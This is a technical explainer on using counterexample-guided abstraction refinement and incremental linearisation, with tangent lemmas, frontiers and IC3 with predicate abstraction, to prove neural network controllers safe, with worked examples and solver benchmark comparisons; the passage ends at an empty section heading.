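# Can counterexample-guided linear abstraction refinement verify the safety of neural network controllers?

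## What does it mean to prove that a neural controller is safe?

A neural controller is a trained neural network that controls a physical or simulated system. At each time step, it reads the system's state and outputs an action, such as a steering correction or a drug dose. Engineers call the system being controlled the plant, and the controller and plant together the closed loop. Proving the closed loop safe means showing mathematically that no run, however long, enters a state its designers have ruled out. Simulation cannot show this because it covers only finitely many of the infinitely many possible runs.

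Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement is an established way to get such proofs for systems too complicated to analyse directly. It starts with a crude simplification of the system and adds detail only where the simplification produces a false alarm. Incremental linearisation is a version for systems whose equations contain products of variables or other nonlinear functions. It replaces these with functions whose values are initially unconstrained, then adds linear facts about them to rule out false alarms. Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Invariant Checking of NRA Transition Systems via Incremental Reduction to LRA*, with aerospace and automotive designs in mind. A neural controller can add thousands of small nonlinear units to such a design, and it is not obvious that the method still works at that scale.

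### The closed loop as a transition system

A transition system consists of state variables, a formula for the initial states and a formula relating each state to its possible next states. *Verification modulo theories* (Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two integers, c and d. Both start at 0, and at every step c grows by d while d grows by 1. The run (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 2), (3, 3), ... never repeats a state, so even this small system has infinitely many reachable states.

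A closed loop has the same form. In each step, the network applies a function N to the state x to compute an action u = N(x), and the plant then computes the next state x' from x and u. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023) writes the step as two formulas joined by "and", one for the network and one for the plant. The action u is only a temporary value, since the network recomputes it from x at each step. The plant's formula may allow several next states to account for wind or sensor noise.

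Each layer of the network multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds constants and applies an activation function to each resulting number. The ReLU activation, max(0, x), outputs 0 for negative inputs and leaves other inputs unchanged, so its graph is two straight pieces that meet at x = 0. S-shaped activations such as the sigmoid and tanh are smooth, bounded curves with one inflection point.

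A loop with a single state variable is enough to show most of the difficulties:

- The state is a real number x.
- The controller is a network with two ReLU neurons, u = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).
- The plant is x' = x · u.
- Initially |x| ≤ 1/2, and the loop is safe as long as |x| ≤ 1.

From x = 1/2, the controller outputs 1/2, and the next two states are 1/4 and 1/16. From x = −1/2, the next two states are −1/4 and −1/16.

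The safety condition here, as is typical, restricts the state of the plant and only indirectly the network. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, use the example of a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The wind shifts by at most 1 per unit of time, the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25, and the claim is that the car never leaves the road. If a network steers the car, proving the claim requires reasoning about the network, but facts about the network alone are not enough, because the car's position also depends on its velocity and the wind. Any proof applies to the mathematical model of the road, wind and car, so its value depends on how accurate that model is.

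### Invariants

A safety invariant is a condition that must hold in every reachable state. A counterexample trace refutes it: a finite sequence of states that starts in an initial state, follows the transition formula and ends in a violation. One trace is enough to show that a system is unsafe. Showing that no trace exists takes a different kind of argument, and the usual one goes through an inductive invariant, a condition with three properties:

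1. Every initial state satisfies it.
2. If a state satisfies it, so does every possible next state.
3. Every state that satisfies it also satisfies the safety invariant.

The first two properties ensure that the condition holds at every step of any run, and the third then ensures that the run is safe. Only the second involves the network and the plant's dynamics. The one-step check asks whether a candidate condition has this second property, and Zhou and Tripakis describe it as often the hardest part of the proof.

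The one-variable loop has a short safety proof. One of the two ReLU terms is always 0 and the other equals |x|, so u = |x| and |x'| = |x| · |x| = x². If |x| ≤ 1, then x² ≤ 1, so each step preserves the condition |x| ≤ 1. This condition is itself the safety invariant, and it holds initially because 1/2 is less than 1.

The condition |x| ≤ 1/2 would also have worked, and it is better in one respect. A step from any state inside it lands within 1/4 of zero, which leaves room for error in the analysis. Under the condition |x| ≤ 1, a state at exactly 1 stays at 1, so an analysis that overestimates the product there by any amount will report a violation. The choice of invariant therefore also determines how precisely the analysis must treat the network and the plant.

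A safety invariant is often true but not inductive, so proving it requires a stronger condition. The 2018 paper by Cimatti and colleagues gives an example with three real variables that start with x ≥ 2, y ≥ 2 and z = x · y. At each step, x and y grow by 1, and z becomes the product of the new values. The invariant z ≥ x + y always holds, but it fails the one-step check because x = y = z = 0 satisfies it and the next state, x = y = z = 1, does not. No run reaches the first of these states, but the invariant alone does not rule it out. The stronger condition "x ≥ 2, y ≥ 2 and z = x · y" rules it out, remains true after every step, and implies the invariant because (x − 1)(y − 1) is then at least 1.

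### What the solver decides

For systems larger than these examples, a program has to do the one-step check. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver takes a logical formula over some theory of numbers or functions and either returns a solution or reports that none exists. To prove an implication, we use the solver to search for a counterexample. In the one-variable loop, we search for numbers x, u and x' with |x| ≤ 1, u = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), x' = x · u and |x'| > 1. If the solver reports that no solution exists, this proves that every step preserves |x| ≤ 1. A solution would show only that the candidate is not inductive, since the system may never reach the offending state, as in the example with x, y and z.

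Most SMT solvers split the work between two procedures, as Cimatti and colleagues explain in their 2023 survey. A propositional solver, which handles only true and false, selects which of the formula's inequalities should hold. A second procedure checks whether any actual numbers fit that selection. If none do, it returns a conflicting subset of the inequalities, and the propositional solver continues the search without that combination.

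The theory of linear real arithmetic allows real variables multiplied by constants, sums of these, comparisons between sums, and logical connectives. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) proves that this theory is decidable, meaning that an algorithm exists that always gives the right answer. The theory of uninterpreted functions adds function symbols whose only rule is that equal inputs give equal outputs. For example, a solver may set f(2, 3) to 7 or to −100, as long as it uses the same value wherever f(2, 3) occurs.

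The one-variable loop is nonlinear in two places. The network has kinks at x = 0, which linear real arithmetic can express by cases: either a neuron's input is at most 0 and its output is 0, or its input is positive and its output equals its input. The plant contains x · u, a product of two variables, which no formula of linear real arithmetic can define, so the plant's nonlinearity is the harder of the two. With sigmoid or tanh neurons, the network would also introduce curves.

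### Bounded and unbounded proofs

Bounded checking gives a weaker guarantee that is much easier to get. It checks whether any run violates the safety condition within k steps. The solver receives k chained copies of the transition formula and a constraint requiring a violation. Any solution is a counterexample trace. If there is no solution, the system is safe for k steps but could still fail at a later step. For example, a position error that grows by a millimetre per step can pass a 100-step check against a one-metre limit but eventually exceed the limit.

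Much of the work on neural controllers gives guarantees of this bounded kind. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) includes a time horizon T in its definition of the closed loop, and a system is safe under that definition if it avoids the unsafe states and reaches its goal within T steps. Tools of this sort typically compute a region that contains every state the loop can be in after one step, then after two, and so on. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system, explains that they stop at a finite horizon because approximation errors compound from step to step until the region is too large to be useful. Daggitt and colleagues note that such tools would not help with the crosswind theorem, which covers the entire drive.

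If a system has finitely many states, checking k steps covers every reachable state once k is large enough, but for a system with real-valued states there is in general no such k, because new states can keep appearing at every depth. An invariant is a statement about all reachable states, so it needs a proof that doesn't depend on a step limit.

An intermediate method, k-induction, uses bounded checks to try to prove safety for runs of any length. The base case checks that no run violates the safety invariant in its first k steps. The induction step checks that any k consecutive states satisfying the invariant lead only to another state that satisfies it. With k = 1, this is the ordinary one-step check applied to the safety invariant itself. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000), in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, described the method for hardware circuits. They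 showed that it always reaches an answer for circuits if the induction step considers only paths that never repeat a state, because a finite circuit has a longest such path.

Infinite systems have no longest path, so the guarantee no longer holds. For example, if the earlier system starts at x = y = −k with z = k², the claim z ≥ x + y holds for k + 1 states in a row, from there through x = y = 0, and fails at x = y = 1. This works for every k, so no depth of induction proves the claim. The failure does not depend on the product, since the survey by Cimatti and colleagues shows it also for the linear system with c and d and the true claim that d ≤ 3 or c > d.

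Two papers nonetheless apply k-induction to neural controllers. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) applies it to networks from reinforcement learning by unrolling the network to depth k + 1, so each increase of k by one adds another copy of the network to the query. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses a k-inductive form of barrier certificates, which are functions of the state that separate the initial states from the unsafe ones. Both methods still need a condition strong enough to exclude the unreachable states that make the induction fail.

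### Abstraction and refinement

An abstraction is a simpler system that allows every behaviour of the real one and possibly more. If the abstraction is safe, so is the real system. If the abstraction is unsafe, the violation may be real, or it may use one of the extra behaviours, in which case it is a spurious counterexample. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, turned this asymmetry into an automatic procedure:

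1. **Abstract.** Build a first, coarse abstraction of the system.
2. **Check.** Look for a violation in the abstraction. If there is none, the real system is safe and the procedure stops.
3. **Test the counterexample.** Determine whether the real system can follow the abstract violation. If it can, report the trace and stop.
4. **Refine.** Add enough detail to exclude the spurious counterexample, and go back to the check.

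In their setting, an abstraction merges states into blocks. One of their examples has twelve states in four blocks, {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9} and {10, 11, 12}, and an abstract path that runs through the blocks in order. To test this path, the procedure follows transitions from all the concrete states in the first block at once. It reaches 4, 5 and 6, then only 9, and from 9 it cannot reach the last block. The abstract path exists because state 7, which is in the same block as 9, has a transition into the last block, but no concrete run reaches 7. Refinement therefore splits the third block to separate 7 from 9. On a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches, three such refinements were enough to expose a previously unknown bug.

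Clarke and colleagues could also prove that the procedure ends, because blocks in a finite state space can only split finitely many times. That argument does not apply to real-valued states, and no other argument can cover every case, because the safety problem for infinite-state systems is undecidable.

In the one-variable loop, a natural abstraction keeps the network as it is and replaces the product x · u with an uninterpreted function f(x, u). The check soon finds a violation, for instance x = 1/2, u = 1/2 and x' = 5, because f is not required to behave like multiplication. Multiplying x by u gives the real next state, 1/4, so the violation is spurious. Refinement requires a lemma, a true fact about the real system that excludes this violation. For example, the linear lemma that f(x, u) lies between −1 and 1 whenever x does and u lies between 0 and 1 would finish the proof at once. A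 person can see that this lemma is the right one, but incremental linearisation has to generate its lemmas mechanically, and it gets many of them from planes tangent to the surface of the product.

A realistic neural controller raises questions at every step of this procedure. Should the abstraction replace the products in the plant, the activations in the network, or whole groups of neurons? What form should a lemma take when the false alarm comes from a kink or an S-shaped curve? How should a counterexample be tested? Running the network from one state takes little compute, but ruling out every concrete run along an abstract path may be as hard as the original problem. Finally, how can the invariant be found? In the one-variable loop it could be read off the safety condition, but this is seldom possible in larger systems.

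## How does incremental linearisation replace nonlinear terms with linear facts?

Incremental linearisation can decide a single formula, such as a one-step check, or guide the search for an invariant of a whole transition system. Deciding a single formula is simpler but still requires all of the method's lemmas about products.

In the one-variable loop, where x' = x · u, the controller's output u lies between 0 and 1 whenever |x| ≤ 1. If we keep only this fact about the network, the one-step check for |x| ≤ 1 comes down to whether |x · u| can exceed 1 when |x| ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ u ≤ 1. It clearly cannot, but the solver has to prove this from linear facts.

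### Products become an unknown function

The method replaces each product of two variables, x · y, with fmul(x, y), where fmul is an uninterpreted function. It splits longer products into pairs, so x · y · z becomes fmul(t, z) with t = fmul(x, y). The new formula is an abstraction of the original, because multiplication is one of the functions fmul could be.

Products with a constant, such as 3x, stay as they are because they are already linear. Training fixes a neural controller's weights, so during verification each layer multiplies its inputs only by constants, and even a weight matrix with a million entries produces no fmul terms.

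In their original paper on the method, Cimatti and colleagues give the solver three groups of axioms about every product at the start:

- Commutativity: fmul(x, y) = fmul(y, x).
- Sign: changing the sign of one factor changes the sign of the result, and changing both leaves it as it was.
- Zero: the result is 0 exactly when a factor is 0, positive when the factors have the same sign, and negative when their signs differ.

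*Incremental Linearization for Satisfiability and Verification Modulo Nonlinear Arithmetic and Transcendental Functions* (Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues, 2018), a longer journal article, adds these axioms only when a candidate solution violates one. Either way, the axioms barely constrain the size of the product. For x = 1 and u = 1, they require only that fmul(x, u) be positive, so the solver can still set it to 2 or 1,000.

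### Tangent planes

Bounds on size come from the geometry of multiplication. The graph of z = x · y is a saddle-shaped surface. At a point (a, b) its height is a · b, its slope in the x direction is b, and its slope in the y direction is a. The tangent plane at that point is therefore

a·b + b·(x − a) + a·(y − b) = b·x + a·y − a·b.

With numbers in place of a and b, this expression is linear in x and y. Subtracting it from the product shows where the plane lies relative to the surface:

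x·y − (b·x + a·y − a·b) = (x − a)·(y − b).

The right-hand side is positive when x and y are both above or both below their values at the tangent point, so the plane is a lower bound for the product there. It is negative when one factor is above and the other below, so the plane is an upper bound there. It is zero on the lines x = a and y = b, where the plane equals the product.

The tangent lemma at (a, b) turns this into three facts about fmul:

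- fmul(a, y) = a·y and fmul(x, b) = b·x.
- If x > a and y < b, or x < a and y > b, then fmul(x, y) < b·x + a·y − a·b.
- If x > a and y > b, or x < a and y < b, then fmul(x, y) > b·x + a·y − a·b.

When the solver returns a spurious solution with x = a and y = b, the method adds the tangent lemma at that point. The lemma's equalities force fmul(a, b) to be a·b, so the solver cannot return that solution again, and its inequalities usually exclude many other spurious ones.

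The monotonicity lemma states that if |x₁| ≤ |x₂| and |y₁| ≤ |y₂|, then |fmul(x₁, y₁)| ≤ |fmul(x₂, y₂)|. This counts as linear because a solver can express an absolute value by cases. In an example from the journal article, the solver incorrectly proposes 7 as the product of 2 and 3, and 5 as the product of 3 and −4. The second value has the wrong sign, which violates a zero axiom, and the pair violates monotonicity because the factors with larger absolute values have the smaller product. The implementation adds every lemma that the candidate violates, including the tangent lemmas at (2, 3) and (3, −4). One lemma would have excluded the candidate, but adding several at once may avoid later rounds.

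### Bounding the product from both sides

Suppose the solver first answers the question about |x · u| with x = 1, u = 1 and fmul(x, u) = 2. The true product is 1, so the solution is spurious. The tangent plane at (1, 1) is x + u − 1, and the lemma's equalities rule out the value 2 at that point. But for x < 1 and u < 1, the lemma gives only a lower bound on fmul(x, u), so the solver can next return x = 1/2, u = 1/2 and fmul(x, u) = 5.

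A tangent lemma at (1/2, 1/2) has the same defect for all smaller values of x and u. The solver can next choose 1/4 for both variables, then 1/8, and so on. It can keep the false value 5 throughout, because each new lemma adds another lower bound, but the proof needs an upper bound.

Cimatti and colleagues prevent such loops with what they call a frontier. For each product, the method keeps one interval for x and one for y, and guarantees that fmul(x, y) has both an upper and a lower bound whenever x or y lies in its interval. Both intervals start as [0, 0], where the zero axioms fix the product. If a new tangent point (a, b) lies outside both intervals, the method extends them to a and b and adds two more tangent lemmas, one at the point that pairs a with the far end of the old interval for y, and one at the point that pairs b with the far end of the old interval for x. Either lemma would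 preserve the guarantee, but the implementation adds both to avoid having to choose.

For the tangent point (1, 1), the two extra points are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both intervals become [0, 1]. In the region that matters for the loop, the three lemmas give these bounds:

| Tangent point | Plane | Bound for −1 < x < 1 and 0 < u < 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | x + u − 1 | fmul(x, u) > x + u − 1 |
| (1, 0) | u | fmul(x, u) < u |
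| (0, 1) | x | fmul(x, u) < x if x > 0, and fmul(x, u) > x if x < 0 |

The solver can now finish the proof by cases:

- If x = 0 or u = 0, the zero axioms give fmul(x, u) = 0.
- If u = 1, the equality fmul(x, 1) = x puts the result between −1 and 1.
- If x > 0 and 0 < u < 1, the result is positive by the zero axioms and less than x by the lemma at (0, 1), and x is at most 1.
- If x < 0 and 0 < u < 1, the result is negative and greater than x, and x is at least −1.

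|fmul(x, u)| > 1 is impossible in every case, so the solver reports that no solution exists. One round of refinement has proved that the step preserves |x| ≤ 1. The proof needs only the zero axioms and the lemma at (0, 1), which came from the frontier. The lemma at the spurious solution was unnecessary.

Refinement finished quickly here, but that depended on where the solver placed its false solution. If it had started with x = u = 1/2, the frontier would have reached only 1/2, leaving no upper bound for larger x and u. The solver could then have returned 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 and so on without ever reaching 1. Linear solvers tend to return corner points of the region they search, so in practice 1 is likely to come up early. Still, the frontier does not guarantee that refinement ends, even in an example this small.

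### Large fractions

Linear solvers of this kind compute with exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. A tangent lemma at (a, b) adds the numbers a, b and a·b to the formula, and combining them in later candidate solutions may produce fractions with even longer numerators and denominators, which slow the arithmetic. A trained network is likely to make this worse, because its weights have many digits and its outputs are sums of products of those weights.

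If a is an unwieldy fraction, the method rounds it down and up and adds tangent lemmas at the two resulting points instead of at (a, b). For a = 1023/1024, these points are (0, b) and (1, b). Only one of a tangent lemma's two equalities, fmul(x, b) = b·x, is enough to exclude a wrong value at (a, b), because it covers every x, including a. This equality is part of the tangent lemma at any point whose second coordinate is b.

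Rounding can also keep a proof from getting stuck in a sequence such as 3/4, 7/8, 15/16, because the method rounds a value just below 1 up to 1 once the fraction becomes too unwieldy. The journal article adds a technique that approximates long fractions by shorter ones and periodically raises the precision, so the solver uses the long versions only when necessary. In the original paper, Cimatti and colleagues describe the frontier and the rounding as crucial for performance.

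### Proofs and real solutions

The method is sound, meaning that any answer it gives is correct. Every lemma is true of ordinary multiplication, so adding lemmas never removes a solution of the original formula. So if the abstract formula has no solution, neither does the original. The method reports a solution only after confirming that every product in it is correct.

Showing that no solution exists is easier than finding one. To show that none exists, the solver only needs lemmas tight enough to rule out false solutions. To find one, it must choose a value for every fmul term that agrees exactly with multiplication, with nothing to guide it to the right value among infinitely many. The method is therefore better suited to proving a system safe, which means showing that no violation exists, than to finding the failure in an unsafe one.

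Kremer (2022), in *Solving nonlinear real arithmetic in cvc5*, illustrates the handicap with a small example from that solver. The formula requires x > 2, y > −1 and x · y < 2. The first candidate is x = 3 and y = 0 with a product of 1. It fails because the product should be 0, even though these values of x and y solve the original formula. A lemma then fixes the product at 0 whenever y = 0, and the solver moves on to x = 3 and y = 1, which is worse because the true product is now 3 and violates x · y < 2.

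To catch such near misses, Cimatti and colleagues search the neighbourhood of each failed candidate. They keep the same inequalities true and false as in the candidate, and fix one factor of each product at its candidate value. This makes every product linear, so the linear solver can look for values of the remaining variables. Their example is x · y = 10 with x and y between 2 and 4. The solver first returns x = 2 and y = 4, whose product is 8. Fixing x = 2 would require y = 5, which is out of range, but fixing y = 4 gives x = 5/2, which satisfies all the constraints.

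This search covers infinitely many candidates at a time, but it misses solutions in which both factors have to change. It also finds only rational solutions. Both solutions of x · x = 2 are irrational, so the method keeps adding lemmas until it runs out of time or memory. *MCSAT Modulo Transcendental Arithmetics* (2026) keeps the refinement loop but removes this restriction by using higher-degree polynomial lemmas, which require a nonlinear solver.

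### Comparison with exact solvers

Exact methods exist for polynomial formulas over the real numbers. The best known, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, divides the space of possible values into finitely many cells within which no polynomial in the formula changes sign. Testing one point in each cell then determines whether the formula has a solution, including an irrational one. The running time can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables. For example, the doubly exponential function 2^(2^n) is about 4 billion for n = 5 and about 18 billion billion for n = 6.

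Incremental linearisation avoids this work by approximating, which is precise enough for many formulas. The journal article illustrates this with the constraints x² + y² ≤ 2, |x| ≥ 1.1 and |y| ≥ 1.1. They have no solution because the two squares add up to at least 2.42. Eight tangent lines, four for each square, prove this by showing that each square is at least 1.12, so the sum is at least 2.24. If the limit were 2.4 instead of 2, these lines would be too loose, and the solver would need tangents closer to 1.1. The margin therefore affects how many lemmas the solver needs, which is another reason to prefer a candidate invariant that leaves some slack.

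To measure the trade-off, Cimatti and colleagues built the method into the solver MathSAT and ran it on all 11,354 real-arithmetic problems in the standard collection SMT-LIB, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. MathSAT proved 5,338 of them unsatisfiable, more than any other solver, while the exact solvers Z3 and Yices proved 5,039 and 5,057. It solved fewer of the satisfiable problems, 3,514 against 4,883 for Z3 and 4,817 for Yices. MathSAT also solved 317 problems that every other solver except CVC4, which implements a version of the same method, failed to solve.

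The results depended heavily on the type of problem. In 7,006 of these problems, the formula is a list of constraints that must all hold. The rest include alternatives, and on those MathSAT solved the most overall, with 3,445 against 2,929 for Yices and 2,920 for Z3. A ReLU controller adds two alternatives to the formula for each neuron, so the results on this second group are probably the better guide to closed loops.

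Solvers based on interval arithmetic, such as dReal, also avoid exact methods. They split the space into small boxes and compute a range for each expression in each box. Where a curve slopes, this approximates it with flat steps, whereas tangent planes follow the slope. These solvers can also give inconclusive answers. For example, dReal returned "maybe satisfiable" on 583 problems that have no solution.

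A solver can use incremental linearisation together with an exact method. *Cooperating Techniques for Solving Nonlinear Real Arithmetic in the cvc5 SMT Solver* (Kremer, Reynolds and colleagues, 2022) combines it with cylindrical algebraic coverings, which are related to the decomposition into cells. The combination can decide any real polynomial formula given enough time. Linear lemmas can rule out false candidates quickly, but a hard formula may still need the slower exact method.

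### Higher powers

Splitting products into pairs works less well for higher powers. The cube x³ becomes fmul(t, x), where t = fmul(x, x), so any looseness in the bounds on the square carries over to the cube. *Revisiting Incremental Linearization for Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic* (Dančo, Chvalovský and Janota, 2026) instead abstracts a power xᵏ, or a mixed product xᵏyˡ, as a single unit with its own lemmas.

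Their main addition uses secants, straight lines through two points of a curve. Suppose that the solver proposes x = v, for a positive v, with a wrong value for xᵏ. The line vᵏ⁻¹·x passes through the curve at 0 and at v. It lies above the curve between these points and below it beyond v, which gives two linear lemmas:

- If 0 ≤ x ≤ v, then xᵏ ≤ vᵏ⁻¹·x.
- If x ≥ v, then xᵏ ≥ vᵏ⁻¹·x.

For a cube and v = 2, the line is 4x. Its main advantage over the tangent at 2 is that it also gives an upper bound, while the tangent bounds the cube only from below for positive x. For a mixed product xᵏ·yˡ with x ≥ v > 0 and y ≥ w > 0, the same idea works in two steps. Replacing yˡ with the number wˡ cannot increase the product, and neither can then replacing xᵏ with vᵏ⁻¹·x, so the result is the linear lower bound vᵏ⁻¹·wˡ·x. Similar lemmas cover negative values and upper bounds.

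For squares, the frontier's tangent lemma already covers these lemmas. Applied to fmul(x, x) at the point (v, 0), it gives the plane v·x and the same two regions. For a product of two different variables, the secant bound is also a case of the tangent lemma, at the point (0, w). The new lemmas therefore add strength only for terms of degree three or higher.

Dančo and colleagues also drop the uninterpreted function and represent each product by a plain new variable. This removes the rule that equal factors give equal products. The abstraction is still sound, because removing a rule can only allow more spurious solutions. When they restored the rule through extra lemmas, their solver, qfn2l, solved 12,421 problems instead of 14,011, so checking the rule hindered the solver more than it helped. The proof for the one-variable loop did not need the rule either, because it involves only one product.

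They tested qfn2l on 25,444 integer problems from SMT-LIB, with 180 seconds for each. MathSAT serves as the comparison with the older lemmas:

| Solver | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | Total | Solved among 1,100 number-theory problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 12,718 | 6,487 | 19,205 | 118 |
| MathSAT | 11,177 | 5,200 | 16,377 | 171 |
| Yices | 10,672 | 5,181 | 15,853 | 119 |
| qfn2l with frontier | 8,377 | 5,709 | 14,086 | 586 |
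| cvc5 | 8,550 | 4,446 | 12,996 | 157 |

The effect of the secants is clearest on the number-theory problems, many of which ask for three cubes with a given sum. For x³ + y³ + z³ = 79, qfn2l found −19, 35 and −33 in about 20 seconds, while the other four solvers ran out of time. Every solver proved the same seven problems unsatisfiable, so the gain in this family is entirely on satisfiable problems.

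The unsatisfiable column matters more for safety proofs. qfn2l solves about 500 more unsatisfiable problems than MathSAT but almost 800 fewer than Z3. Z3's lead is recent. *Incremental Linearization*, an overview of the method by Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues, reported that MathSAT solved the most integer problems, 16,716 of 23,876, while Z3 solved fewer than 10,000. The two experiments used different time limits and problem sets, but those differences probably don't explain such a large change in ranking.

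qfn2l solved only 75 more problems with the frontier, although Cimatti and colleagues had found it crucial. This may be because the secant lemmas already supply many of the upper bounds that the frontier is meant to provide.

The plant determines how much of this applies to controllers. The secant inequalities hold for real numbers as well as integers, although Dančo and colleagues tested them only on integers. Some of their other lemmas hold only for integers, such as the fact that no integer has a cube strictly between 8 and 27. The secants could help with a plant that has cubic terms, but for x' = x · u they would add nothing to the tangent lemmas.

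## How does the method prove an invariant, and how well did it do?

The proof for the one-variable loop only had to check a given candidate invariant, |x| ≤ 1. For most systems nobody knows a suitable candidate in advance, so the method must also search for one. Cimatti and colleagues used the search procedure of an existing model checker, a program that automatically proves or refutes invariants of transition systems.

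### Why the abstraction covers the whole system

An unmodified model checker could send nonlinear queries to a solver that handles products. This works for bounded checking and k-induction, which send a few large queries and need only an answer to each. IC3, a stronger search algorithm, sends many small queries. In *Infinite-state Invariant Checking with IC3 and Predicate Abstraction*, Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues report that their version of IC3 needed a median of about 1,500 queries per program across 48 C programs, and 1.1 million for one of them.

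Many of IC3's queries have solutions, and incremental linearisation does worst on those queries. Some versions of IC3 may also need the solver to eliminate a variable from a formula or extract a reusable fact from a refutation, and nonlinear solvers rarely offer efficient ways to do this. In their 2023 survey, Cimatti and colleagues still consider it impractical to put a nonlinear solver directly inside IC3.

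Cimatti and colleagues therefore replace the products in the transition system itself. Every x · y in the initial formula, the transition formula and the safety invariant becomes fmul(x, y), so the model checker works only with linear arithmetic and an uninterpreted function. The method returns to true multiplication only when the model checker reports a violation.

### Frames

Aaron Bradley introduced IC3 in 2011 for finite systems such as hardware circuits. It builds an inductive invariant gradually, from a sequence of conditions F₀, F₁, ..., Fₖ called frames. F₀ describes the initial states. Each later frame Fᵢ holds in every state that the system can reach within i steps, and possibly in others. The frames always have three properties:

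- Each frame implies the next one.
- Every step from a state in Fᵢ ends in a state in Fᵢ₊₁.
- Every frame before the last implies the safety invariant.

IC3 alternates between two phases. In the blocking phase, it searches for a state that satisfies the last frame but violates the safety invariant, then uses the solver to check whether any step from the previous frame leads to that state. If none does, IC3 adds a clause to the last frame that excludes the state. It first tries to strengthen the clause, so that it excludes a larger region, by dropping parts of the state's description as long as every state that fits the shorter description is also unreachable in one step.

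If a step can lead to the bad state, the solver returns a predecessor, called a counterexample to induction. IC3 tries to exclude this predecessor from its own frame in the same way, which may produce another predecessor one frame earlier. Eventually IC3 either excludes the whole chain or follows it back to an initial state, in which case the chain is a counterexample trace.

Once the last frame implies the safety invariant, the propagation phase opens a new frame and copies into each frame the clauses of the previous one that still hold after one step. The search ends if two neighbouring frames, Fᵢ and Fᵢ₊₁, become identical. Every step from Fᵢ ends in Fᵢ₊₁, so their shared condition is then an inductive invariant.

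Each of these queries concerns a single step. *Extended CTG Generalization and Dynamic Adjustment of Generalization Strategies in IC3* (2025), which works on the finite version, notes that IC3 needs to unroll the system at most once. For a neural controller, each query therefore contains one copy of the network, whereas bounded checking to depth k puts k copies into one formula.

### Predicates

On a system with infinitely many states, the procedure can go on excluding bad states one at a time forever. *IC3 Modulo Theories via Implicit Predicate Abstraction* (Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues, 2013) addresses this by running IC3 on predicates. A predicate is a condition on the state, such as d ≤ 3, and states that satisfy exactly the same predicates are treated as one abstract state. With n predicates, there are at most 2ⁿ abstract states, so the search ends for any fixed set of predicates.

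An abstract step leads from one abstract state to another if at least one real step leads from a state in the first to a state in the second. Older tools computed all abstract steps in advance, which becomes impractical with a few dozen predicates. Implicit abstraction avoids this by building the abstraction into each query. The solver may replace the current state with any other state that agrees with it on all predicates, take a real step from there, and replace the result in the same way.

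The system with c and d from the first section shows the effect. Both variables start at 0, each step adds d to c and 1 to d, and the claim is that d ≤ 3 or c > d. The initial formula and the claim supply four predicates: c = 0, d = 0, d ≤ 3 and c ≤ d. IC3 soon finds this abstract trace:

1. c = 0 and d = 0.
2. c = 0 and 0 < d ≤ 3.
3. c ≠ 0, d > 3 and c ≤ d, which violates the claim.

The real system moves from (0, 0) to (0, 1). The second abstract step instead starts from (0, 3), which leads to (3, 4). The predicates do not distinguish (0, 1) from (0, 3), so the abstraction allows the switch.

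To test such a trace, the algorithm uses the solver to search for a real run through the same abstract states. None exists here, because d is only 2 after two steps. The algorithm then derives new predicates from the refutation by interpolation. If we cut the trace at its second state, an interpolant is a condition on that state that follows from the part of the trace before the cut and contradicts the part after it. The condition d ≤ 2 is an interpolant because it holds after one step and no state with d ≤ 2 can reach d > 3 in the next. The algorithm takes an interpolant at each cut and adds every inequality in these interpolants as a predicate, which is enough to exclude the false trace. It keeps the clauses it has already found, since extra predicates can only remove abstract steps.

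After four refinements of this kind, IC3 proves the claim with an invariant that comes down to four cases:

- If d is 0 or 1, then c = 0.
- If d = 2, then c ≥ 1.
- If d = 3, then c ≥ 3.
- If d ≥ 4, then c > d.

Cimatti and colleagues prove that the algorithm succeeds if it ever holds a set of predicates sufficient for the proof, but interpolation is not guaranteed to produce such a set. In their experiments on 110 C programs, the algorithm solved 73 when it had to find all its predicates itself and 94 when a separate program analysis supplied some at the start. Redundant predicates did much less harm than missing ones. Some runs accumulated as many as 800 predicates, and removing the redundant ones had little effect on the running time.

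### From a false trace to a lemma

The complete method has two refinement loops, one inside the other, because a trace can be false for two reasons. If there are too few predicates, IC3 may jump between states that it cannot tell apart, and the inner loop adds predicates. If fmul takes values that multiplication does not, a trace can be a genuine run of the linear system and still be impossible in the real one. More predicates would not help with such a trace, so the outer loop adds lemmas about fmul:

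1. **Search.** IC3 with implicit abstraction either proves the abstract system safe, which ends the whole procedure, or returns a trace.
2. **Unroll.** The method chains copies of the transition formula to the length of that trace and requires a violation.
3. **Decide.** Incremental linearisation, applied to this one formula, either finds a real counterexample or refutes the formula with a set of lemmas.
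4. **Translate.** The method rewrites the lemmas so that they apply to every step, and adds them to the abstract system.

In the second step, Cimatti and colleagues keep only the length of the trace that IC3 found, so the formula covers every possible violation of that length. The formula could instead fix all the states in the trace, or just some of the variables, such as those that occur only in linear constraints. Keeping only the length makes the formula harder to solve, but refuting it rules out all those violations at once.

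The method must translate the lemmas because they refer to numbered copies of the variables, such as x and y after the third step. A lemma that mentions only the initial copy goes into the initial formula. If all its variables belong to one later step, the method adds it to the transition formula twice, once for the current state and once for the next. A lemma about two neighbouring steps becomes a constraint between the current state and the next. A fact needed at step 3 then becomes available at every step, including steps that no trace has reached yet.

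The solver produces more lemmas than the proof needs, and keeping them all would slow down each of IC3's later queries. The method therefore checks the translated lemmas against the unrolled formula and gets an unsatisfiable core from the solver, which is a subset of the constraints that is already contradictory. It then discards the lemmas outside the core.

### Lemmas that span several steps

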